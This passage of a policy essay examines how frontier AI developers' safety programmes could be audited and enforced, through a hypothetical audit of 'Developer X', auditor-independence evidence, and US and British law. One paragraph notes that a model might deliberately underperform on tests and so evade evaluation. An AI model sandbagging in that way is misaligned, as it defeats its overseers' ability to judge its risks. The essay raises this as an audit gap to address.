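1. Fix the risks and the models in scope. The assessor lists the risks before opening the framework, starting from the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Otherwise a risk that the developer left out will be missing from the assessment too. The assessor also needs a list of every model the developer runs, including those that only its staff use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor approves a well-controlled public product and misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company.
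2. Read the framework, its earlier versions and the internal manuals behind it. Mark every commitment specific enough that someone could show the developer had broken it.
3. Test the thresholds. Ask what result would cross each one, and check whether a model that everyone agrees is dangerous would have crossed it. If the framework has no thresholds, give several decision-makers the same anonymous test results and see whether they reach the same decision.
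4. Repeat a random sample of evaluations. The assessor picks the sample, uses stronger methods where the developer's were weak, and confirms that the developer tested the same version it released.
5. Trace past decisions. For each release, put the test reports, internal objections and final approval in date order, and look for a finding that changed something.
6. Compare staff and budget with the workload.
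7. Compare incidents and near misses with what the developer had predicted.
8. Write reasons. The report gives the evidence for each finding and explains what would change it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, treating the missing evidence as unfavourable. They note that financial auditing has similar rules. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record. Conclusions would lapse when the model or its safeguards change.

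### The procedure applied to Developer X

Suppose an assessor spends three months at Developer X, the company with the twelve-page framework and the "appropriate" testing. X ran 120 evaluations last year, and the assessor repeats 20 of them. All the findings below are invented. "Proof" means that X has had a chance to explain and no plausible innocent explanation remains.

| Step | Finding | Weight |
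|---|---|---|
| Scope | The framework never mentions an internal coding agent that can change X's own servers. | Doubt |
| Framework | Only 5 of its 48 statements are specific enough to break. An internal test manual is much better. | Doubt |
| Thresholds | Three senior staff judge the same ten anonymous files and all agree on four. | Doubt |
| Evaluations | 6 of the 20 used weak prompting: one plain request per task, and no tools. | Doubt |
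| Evaluations | In one of those 6, better prompting raises the score on cyberattack tasks from 0 of 25 to 11 of 25. X had released that model without cyber safeguards because of the zero. | Proof |
| Decisions | X has made nine releases and never delayed one. | Doubt |
| Decisions | For four of the nine, the test report has a later date than the release, and X has no earlier drafts. | Proof |
| Staff | Two people read 30,000 monitoring alerts a week, with no software to sort them. | Proof |
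| Incidents | X predicted that its biology filter would stop 99% of attempts to get round it. It stopped 94% of 1,000 known attempts. X noticed and retrained it. | Doubt |

The count of six weak evaluations proves little by itself, although it looks like the worst result. When the assessor repeats the six properly, five give much the same score as before. The sample is also small, so the year's 120 evaluations could include anywhere from about 15 to 65 weak ones.

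The cyber evaluation is different, because X relied on a wrong result when it released a model. If repeating the evaluation properly would have cost $5,000, X could not argue under the British test that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

X's record of never delaying a release does not by itself show that its safety programme is inadequate, since its engineers may have fixed problems early enough to keep to the schedule. The late test reports are harder to explain, because a report that nobody had begun to write cannot have influenced the decision to release.

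The two people who read the alerts have less than ten seconds for each one, even if they spend a full 40-hour week on nothing else. That finding is more useful than the share of X's budget that goes to safety, because nobody knows what the right share is.

Three people tossing coins would all agree on about a quarter of the files, so agreement on thresholds in four files out of ten is hardly better than chance. Ten files are too few to be sure of that, and the assessor should repeat the exercise with more. The filter's failure rate was six times what X had predicted, so the prediction was wrong. But X noticed and responded, which is some evidence that this part of the programme works.

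The assessor should therefore find X's programme inadequate on cyber risk, the timing of release decisions and monitoring, and should leave the question of biological risk open. Because these findings are specific, X can tell what to fix. It could restrict the one model's cyber abilities, repeat the other 100 evaluations with better prompting, and wait for each model's test report before releasing it. X kept to its framework throughout, so an assessor who checked only compliance might have found nothing wrong.

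Finding no flaws in the sample would not have proved the evaluations sound. If 6 of the 120 evaluations had been flawed, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about one time in three.

### Who should do the judging

The EU code starts with the developer's judgement because the developer knows most about its own models and can assess them at the lowest cost. But X's staff had already accepted the zero on the cyber tests, and the same people would probably accept it again.

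A court does not depend on the developer for income and can compel it to hand over documents. But a court usually acts after the harm, and on one dispute at a time. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Illinois act, according to National Law Review (2026), so an injured person would have to rely on other law.

A private body can specialise and pay salaries that attract experts. Some federal bills would have the government license such bodies. But a company that chooses and pays its own assessor can choose a lenient one.

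A government examiner can have legal powers that a private body lacks, such as the power to demand evidence or stop a release. But it may lack the expertise to use those powers well, or the will to use them. TD Bank's regulators seem to have lacked the will for years.

Field experiments on pollution and workplace safety give some evidence on how to choose. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, polluting plants had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant picked its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. The other had a new one:

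- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers measured a random sample of the plants again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined index, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

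The Gujarat trial is strong evidence against letting a frontier developer hire its own auditor. The auditors in Gujarat were reading an instrument and still reported the results their clients wanted, and an AI auditor has far more room to judge generously. But the trial changed several things at once and does not show which one mattered most, so a drafter should copy all of them where possible. The AI equivalent of re-measuring a chimney's emissions would be for a second team to repeat part of the auditor's testing.

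Illinois already requires large developers to pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legislature could finance a central fund by adding the cost of audits to that charge, and let the agency assign the auditors.

A central fund would also help because the industry is small. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, on equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%, but METR found only twelve companies with frameworks. If a fund pays and the agency assigns the work, no single developer can threaten to take its fees elsewhere. The fund can't remove every conflict of interest, because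 many experts own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one.

Random assignment works less well for deciding where inspectors look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a trial with 960 plants that the same four researchers ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator. They doubled the inspection rate for half the plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than those inspectors chose themselves. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. That figure comes from a statistical model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than a direct comparison. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about the plants, which suggests that its inspectors could have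 chosen better with better information.

Based on the two Gujarat results, a company should not choose its assessor, but the assessor should be free to choose what to examine. At Developer X, the assessor could add ten evaluations of the most capable models to the random sample of 20. The random sample would show how common weak testing is, and the ten chosen evaluations would be more likely to reveal the most dangerous mistake.

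Direct government inspection can also make workplaces safer. California's workplace safety agency picked some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, matched 409 inspected employers with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. The inspected employers went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The study found no sign that they lost jobs or sales as a result. (Anyone relying on the figures from these three experiments should confirm them in the original papers.)

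The California inspectors had detailed rules to enforce, and injuries were common enough to count. Neither is true of catastrophic AI risk. The result still weakens the claim that inspections only produce paperwork, and gives some reason to doubt that they must lead to job losses in an industry.

### What the Illinois and California audit laws test

No frontier developer in the United States has yet had to be audited under these laws. Illinois's audit requirement will be the first to take effect. Under the enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly, each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

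The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can make it work on site and restrict note-taking. Its signed report must cover:

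- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry them out
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest

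This is mainly a compliance audit, because the enacted section still requires only descriptions. An auditor can confirm that X reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" without assessing whether the mitigations are adequate.

The audit could still catch some of X's failings. X would struggle to show that it published its transparency reports on time for the four releases that preceded their test reports. The assessment of internal controls might also reveal that the people reading alerts are overloaded. Because the ban on misleading statements is in the same section, a determined auditor could ask whether X was reasonable to call its cyber testing "appropriate". But the act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any evaluation, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has little reason to repeat one voluntarily.

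The state also sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The act also allows redactions if they ask for access to the report itself, so an official who doubts the auditor's conclusion may not be able to check the evidence behind it. National Law Review reports that a developer that fails to obtain an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The penalty gives developers a reason to hire an auditor, but not necessarily to choose a thorough one.

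SB 813, which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of an AI system. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This rule is sensible because it gives a developer some credit for a good audit but lets a court question a poor one.

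AB 1405, the companion law, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. The auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This is one of the most useful provisions in either law, because it lets a reader tell a thorough audit that found no problems from one that checked very little. However, the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

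The independence rules in AB 1405 bar auditors from reviewing their own work and exclude anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer days after signing a favourable report.

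Neither Californian law by itself requires an audit to judge whether a safety programme is adequate. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls "necessary for compliance with state law", so an audit can be no more demanding than the state law it checks against. Under SB 53, the audit would again mostly check compliance. If California later adopted an adequacy standard, the definition would cover it without amendment.

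According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill's June draft would have gone further by creating a seven-member commission to write "advanced safety standards". Auditors applying those standards would have judged "the adequacy of any measures adopted" against foreseeable risks, and whether the remaining level of risk was appropriate. The final text omits both the commission and the standards.

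The same committee analysis quotes a proposal, published by Anthropic in June 2026, that addresses adequacy more directly than any enacted audit law. Outside evaluators would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's assessment of the level of risk. They would be largely free to publish their concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review. A published disagreement would not stop a release, but it would give a regulator or court a reasoned opinion to start from.

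More audit laws seem likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027.

### How deep an audit goes

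The Illinois act requires an auditor to report its methods but sets no minimum depth for the audit. One company could pay for a three-week review and another for a six-month investigation, and both could publish the words "substantially complied". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
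|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled prompting; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless work, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
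| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by about the middle of the year with some investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The assessment of Developer X is roughly an AAL-2 audit, since it repeats a sample of evaluations and traces real decisions. A limited AAL-1 audit might have relied largely on X's own description of its testing.

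The cost is small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit is 0.2% of that revenue.

An assurance level measures how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor. One of the paper's sample conclusions for AAL-2 is that the company followed its release procedure, which is a finding about compliance. The paper recommends that auditors also judge companies against best practice, but acknowledges that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria. A law that required an AAL-2 audit would still need its own adequacy standard for the auditor to apply.

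The proposal's rules on payment are also too weak. It calls for research on alternatives to payment by the developer, with progress by the end of 2026, but requires outside payment only at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat auditors failed at the simplest kind of measurement, without anyone using sophisticated methods to deceive them, so a drafter should separate payment from the developer at the lowest level too. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models or promote AI auditing, including Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but they are another reason to let someone outside the profession set the terms of payment.

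### Whether governments have the expertise

Critics of government assessment argue that officials can't judge a technology that its own developers barely understand. The states' choice of agencies supports this argument. Illinois put an emergency management agency in charge of its frontier AI act, and California put an agency that runs general government services in charge of its auditor laws. AI companies can also pay far more than a state government can, which makes it hard to recruit good testers and harder to keep them.

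Britain shows that a government can build a capable testing team. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, worked with its US counterpart in late 2024 to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In December 2025 it reported having tested more than 30 advanced models. (The joint tests and this figure both need checking against the institute's own publications.) The institute has also worked with Anthropic on running tests in a sealed computing environment, where neither side can see the other's secrets. By January 2026 they had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

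This record only partly answers the objection. The institute has tested models with their developers' cooperation, which is easier than examining a company that resists. Testing a model is also a narrower job than judging a whole programme. An American state could not quickly build the equivalent of a national institute, although several states could share one.

But a regulator does not need to be expert in everything. At Developer X, anyone could have found the late test reports by checking dates, and simple division revealed the problem with the alerts. Only the cyber evaluation needed specialists, and an agency could hire a private body for that work and still make the decision itself. Yearly AAL-2 audits of twelve developers, at $1 million each, would cost about $12 million, which a charge on the developers could cover.

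The agency would still need a few people who can tell good testing from bad, or it would end up accepting whatever its contractor reports. It would also need the unredacted evidence, because even experts could not properly check an auditor's conclusion about X's cyber tests if X had blacked out the results.

Some risks would remain too hard for any current assessor to judge. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, repeating the test may produce the same low score. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to investigate such behaviour, but finding no sign of it would be weak evidence that the model is safe. The assessor should then report that the evidence is inconclusive, and the law has to determine whether the developer may go ahead.

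## Making a flexible standard enforceable

When the assessor reports that Developer X tested its model's cyber abilities too weakly, X's lawyers argue that it would be unfair to penalise X. They say X had a duty to reduce risk so far as was reasonably practicable, but nobody had told it to give the model tools or to make 100 attempts at each task.

This argument has force in US constitutional law because due process requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing them. An adequacy standard is vague on purpose, so a drafter needs to know how much vagueness the courts will accept. The best evidence comes from data security, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced a very open standard since 2005. One federal appeals court let an FTC case go ahead and another struck down an FTC order, but the two courts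 answered different questions.

### A broad statute can bind a company

The FTC Act bans "unfair" business practices but has no rules on passwords or firewalls. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

The Third Circuit ruled for the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). According to the FTC, hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one or more hotels, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the company that made the software. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no notice of which security practices the law required.

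The court readily rejected this argument. Wyndham was entitled to relatively little notice, because the law was civil and regulated business, and companies can look up the law before they act. The FTC Act's test also gave Wyndham some guidance, since it required the company to weigh the probability and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of better security, much as in the Hand formula. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said a company has no right to a law precise enough to "eliminate all close calls". Notice is fair if the company can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful.

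Wyndham's case was far from borderline. The FTC alleged that it had no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files. The court thought the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices, and had filed a complaint against another company with very similar allegations. The guidebook created no duties, but it could have helped Wyndham predict what a court might decide.

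The judges did not decide whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair, because the appeal came before any trial. They noted that a civil penalty harsh enough to resemble a criminal one might require clearer notice. They also applied the lower level of notice because they were interpreting the statute themselves. When a court has to defer to an agency's reading, a company can demand "ascertainable certainty" about that reading, because the agency may choose a stricter meaning than a court would.

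A statute requiring reasonably practicable precautions should therefore survive a challenge from a developer with glaring faults. X's fault is less glaring than a missing firewall, but its internal test manual was much better than its framework. If the manual's instructions included giving the model tools, X could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the criticism.

### A vague order may be unenforceable

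The 11th Circuit ruled against the FTC in *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). LabMD was a medical laboratory whose billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, against company policy. An outside company used LimeWire to download a file of consumers' personal information. In 2016 the FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and therefore unfair, and ordered the laboratory to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information for at least 20 years.

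The court threw out the order after imagining how a judge would enforce it. Suppose the FTC complains that the programme lacks a measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as it must before a court can hold LabMD in contempt. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, and the judge would end up managing the company. The maximum penalty was $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, so a continuing violation could cost LabMD about $15 million a year.

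The decision is narrower than it may look:

- The court decided that this order was unenforceable because it named no specific act that LabMD had to do or stop doing.
- It did not decide whether poor data security can be an unfair practice. It assumed for the sake of argument that it can.
- It did not hold that the FTC Act itself gives too little notice, so it doesn't contradict *Wyndham*.
- It did not stop the FTC from ordering specific measures. The judges suggested that an order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

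The 11th Circuit's reasoning is open to criticism, because courts regularly settle disputes between experts about reasonable care in negligence trials. But in a contempt hearing, a court punishes a company for disobeying an order it has already received, so the order has to be clear beforehand. A court can decide whether a company broke a statutory duty of care as it would in a negligence trial, after hearing experts from both sides.

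The general standard therefore belongs in the statute, and an order against one company should be specific. An order telling X to "maintain reasonable cyber evaluations" would be vulnerable under *LabMD*, but an order to repeat its other 100 evaluations by 31 March, with the model allowed to run code and try each task 100 times, would not.

The FTC changed its orders in much this way, and it cites *LabMD* as one of the reasons. Its seven data security orders of 2019 kept the general duty to run a security programme but added specific safeguards aimed at the problems in each complaint, such as encryption, access controls or yearly training. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions and could not withhold documents from the FTC on certain grounds of privilege. Every two years, the FTC could decide whether to reject an assessor. Each company's board had to receive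 the written programme annually, and a senior officer had to certify compliance.

The FTC still imposes the general duty. Its settlement with the web-hosting company GoDaddy again required a comprehensive security programme and an outside review every two years, with a possible penalty of up to $51,744 per violation. But a company that agrees to an order has little reason to challenge it, so these settlements don't show how a court would treat the general duty if a company fought it.

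### Who decides what "adequate" means

For 40 years, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still look to the agency's view for guidance, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it.

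The ruling may still leave room for a standard whose main word is "adequate", because the Court recognised that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives an agency discretion. Congress can expressly let the agency define a term or fill in the details of a scheme. It can also let the agency regulate within the limits of a flexible word, such as the Court's examples "appropriate" and "reasonable". A judge then checks that Congress could give the agency this power, that the agency stayed within it and that it reasoned properly. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that courts still review such policy choices under the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" test. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, flexible words of this kind are likely to be among the most reliable ways to delegate.

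Small differences in drafting could therefore decide who has the last word:

| Wording in a federal statute | Who decides what is adequate |
|---|---|
| "A developer shall take adequate measures against catastrophic risk." | Probably the court, with the agency's view as advice |
| "A developer shall take adequate measures against catastrophic risk, as the agency defines them by rule." | The agency, within the limits of the statute |

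The second version suits frontier AI better, because an agency with testers can revise a rule faster than courts can develop case law. Following *Wyndham*, however, a court may demand much clearer notice if the agency's own choice determines what a developer must do. The agency would then have to publish its rule before penalising anyone under it, and could rely on the general duty only for failings that a developer should have recognised without the rule.

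A legislature can also delegate too much power to a regulator. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency. Challengers used the doctrine against a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, because the regulator, with help from a private company, sets the charges that pay for it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, with Justice Kagan reasoning that Congress had set a meaningful limit by telling the regulator to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the programmes. "Adequate" is about as precise as "sufficient", so it should pass too, particularly if the statute names the risks and the factors to weigh.

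The Court also upheld the private company's role, because the company gave only non-binding advice and the regulator made every decision. A federal law that uses independent verification organisations is therefore much safer legally if they report to an official who decides whether a developer has complied than if their certificates settle the question.

These rulings concern federal agencies. State courts have their own rules on deference and delegation, and those in California or New York may be more or less favourable to an agency. The fair notice requirement also applies to the states.

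### Juries and published opinions

The Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits who may impose a penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a fund manager and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that they had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment because the penalty was meant to punish and deter. Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the firm Skadden, wrote in *Supreme Court Holding That SEC Actions Seeking Civil Penalties for Securities Fraud* that the decision called other agencies' in-house procedures into question.

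An adequacy standard modelled on reasonable care may be especially open to challenge over the right to a jury trial, because it resembles negligence, which juries have decided for centuries. The Fifth Circuit used that comparison in April 2025 when it cancelled the Federal Communications Commission's $57 million penalty against AT&T over customers' location data. Later that year, the Second Circuit and the D.C. Circuit upheld similar penalties against other phone companies, partly because those companies could have obtained a jury trial by refusing to pay and waiting for the government to sue. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to settle the disagreement, so drafters will need to check how it ruled.

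A federal drafter can avoid most of this risk by letting the agency issue corrective orders itself and go to court for penalties. Corrective orders are not damages or fines, so they give companies much weaker grounds for demanding a jury. The agency also explains its decision, whereas the Skansen jury left companies guessing. SB 53 does not raise this problem, because the Seventh Amendment's jury right does not bind the states. In any case, only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and must do so in court.

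Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 create a risk for disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California had probably violated social media companies' free speech rights by making them report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a duty to write reports on how online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports were confidential and companies had to give them only to the state, on request.

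Both rulings were preliminary, and both concerned opinions about what users see online, not pathogen tests or the security of model weights. Still, a developer could argue that a state forces it to publish opinions when it demands an account of catastrophic risk. A duty to run tests and install safeguards is easier to defend against that argument because it regulates conduct. An adequacy standard may therefore be less vulnerable to this challenge than the disclosure laws that legislatures chose as the milder option.

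### The British solution

Britain has enforced a general safety duty for half a century. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not expose its employees or the public to risk. Breaching this duty is a crime, even though the act does not list the precautions an employer must take.

The first is the burden of proof. Section 40 makes the defendant prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a farm worker had died when his dumper truck overturned, and the defendants complained that prosecutors had not identified exactly what they should have done differently. The House of Lords held that the act requires employers to achieve a result, so prosecutors only have to prove that the defendant exposed someone to a real risk. The defendant then has to prove its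 defence on the balance of probabilities. Lord Hope added that the act does not cover trivial or purely hypothetical risks. If the danger is not obvious from the facts, prosecutors may also need to explain it in more detail.

Section 40 would change the result of the 11th Circuit's imagined hearing. If two equally good experts disagreed about x, the company would lose because it had not proved its case. Although the rule seems harsh in a criminal trial, the Court of Appeal accepted it in *R v Davies* in 2002, partly because the employer knows best what it did and why. That reason is even stronger for a frontier developer, which may be the only party with access to its models. A US legislature would have more freedom to copy section 40 for civil penalty cases than for criminal ones.

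In Developer X's case, the regulator would only have to show that the repeated cyber evaluation revealed a real risk to the public. X would then have to explain why it could not have tested the model properly before release.

The second feature is the approved code of practice, which HSE can issue for a particular kind of work with a minister's consent. Ignoring a code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors prove that a company didn't follow a relevant part of the code, the court treats the company as having breached its duty unless it shows that it met the duty another way. The code gives most companies a clear way to comply, while a company with a better method can still use that method.

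The third is the notice. An inspector who thinks a company is breaking the law can issue an improvement notice, which identifies the duty, gives reasons and sets a deadline of at least 21 days. If the work involves a risk of serious injury, the inspector can stop it at once with a prohibition notice. Either notice may spell out what to do or offer a choice of remedies. Failing to comply is an offence for which an individual can go to prison.

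A notice turns the general duty into the kind of specific command that *LabMD* requires. For example, a notice could require X to finish each model's test report before release and to have enough staff or software to examine all 30,000 weekly alerts. X would know what it had to do, but other companies would not have to do the same.

Companies can appeal to a tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. In 2013 an inspector banned the use of corroded stairs and walkways on a North Sea installation run by Chevron. Later tests showed the metal was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal could consider those tests, even though the inspector did not have the results at the time. An AI law needs the same rule, because officials will sometimes halt a model on early evidence that better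 testing contradicts.

The British system works best when an inspector can recognise the hazard. Anyone can see a missing guard on a machine, but finding X's faults took an assessor three months. (The British provisions and cases, and the phone company and Ninth Circuit rulings, need checking in the original texts before anyone relies on them.)

### How formulas return through guidance

Once a law imposes a general duty, companies ask what will satisfy it. The regulator publishes guidance that recommends, say, twelve tests. Developers run only those twelve, and their lawyers cite the guidance whenever anyone asks for more. The flexible standard has then become a checklist, even though the statute hasn't changed.

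A safe harbour treats a company as compliant, or protects it from liability, if it takes specified steps. Companies have a fair case for wanting one, because it gives them the certainty that Kaplow valued in rules, and a small company may not be able to afford lawyers to predict what a court will decide. But a safe harbour usually works best when the list of steps is new, and it becomes more dangerous as the list ages.

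A 2018 Ohio law on data breaches addresses part of this problem by giving a company a defence to some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. When the framework is revised, the company has a year to conform to the new version. A year is a long time in frontier AI, though, and the standard stays current only if someone else revises the framework.

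A drafter could give guidance legal weight without letting it replace the duty:

1. A developer that follows current guidance is presumed to have done enough about the matters that the guidance covers.
2. The presumption ends if the developer knew, or proper testing would have shown it, that a serious risk remained.
3. Each piece of guidance loses this effect after twelve months unless the regulator renews it.
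4. A developer may use another method if it can show that the method is at least as effective.

Suppose guidance issued in January recommends ten attempts at each cyber task, and X's model solves 2 of 25 tasks when tested that way. In April, free software is released that lets anyone run hundreds of attempts cheaply. X's engineers try it, and the model solves 14. An unconditional safe harbour would let X release the model in May based on the first score. Under the second clause, X has to act on what its engineers found.

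If the clause covered only what a developer knew, it would reward developers for not looking for problems. The words "proper testing would have shown it" are meant to prevent this, but they bring back some of the uncertainty that the guidance was supposed to remove. The regulator could reduce that uncertainty by telling every developer about new attack methods and near misses, so that none could claim not to know about them.

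Any presumption also gives up part of the advantage of section 40. Where a presumption applies, the regulator has to prove that the guidance was not enough, instead of the developer having to prove that it could not have done more. That trade-off is reasonable for measures that experts understand well, such as basic protection of model weights. For loss of control, where nobody can yet write a reliable list of measures, a regulator should publish advice without a presumption.

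Expiry dates can be unfair to developers because an understaffed agency may forget to renew good guidance. A drafter can reduce this unfairness by letting expired guidance still count as ordinary evidence of what a careful developer would do. But without an expiry date, neither the agency nor the developers have much reason to revisit guidance that suits them.

### What the penalty is worth

A clear and lawful standard won't change much if breaking it is cheap. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for a violation is at most $200,000, while the safeguard costs $40 million. Even if detection were certain, the company would save $39 million by leaving the safeguard out. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $200 million to match the safeguard's cost.

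The Attorney General could try to count many violations, but it would take 200 of them at the same 20% chance to make up the difference. Leaving out a safeguard violates SB 53 only if the developer promised that safeguard in its framework.

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The table uses the same 20% chance and an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 per euro.

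| Regime and company | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Share of the $40 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, any large developer | $1 million | $200,000 | 0.5% |
| EU, turnover of $500 million | About $17 million | About $3.5 million | 9% |
| EU, turnover of $6.7 billion | About $200 million | About $40 million | 100% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $120 million | 300% |

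The European fine can deter a very large company but gives one of X's size little reason to buy the safeguard. Even large companies would be deterred less than the table suggests, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and companies can appeal for years. But the table covers only the fine, and companies have other reasons to comply. Many obey the law without calculating their chances, and a public finding of unsafe conduct can drive away customers and staff.

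A percentage also means that a small developer pays a far smaller fine than a large one whose model is equally dangerous. A legislature could set a higher fixed minimum for the most serious violations, or set the fine at the amount the company saved by omitting the safeguard, divided by the chance of detection. Here that would be $40 million divided by 0.2, again $200 million. X might be unable to pay it, so fines have a practical limit too.

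Unlike a penalty, an order to correct or halt requires the company to install the safeguard. The European Commission already has such powers. SB 53 itself provides for a civil penalty, but California's Attorney General can seek court orders under other laws, and some pending bills would add corrective powers.

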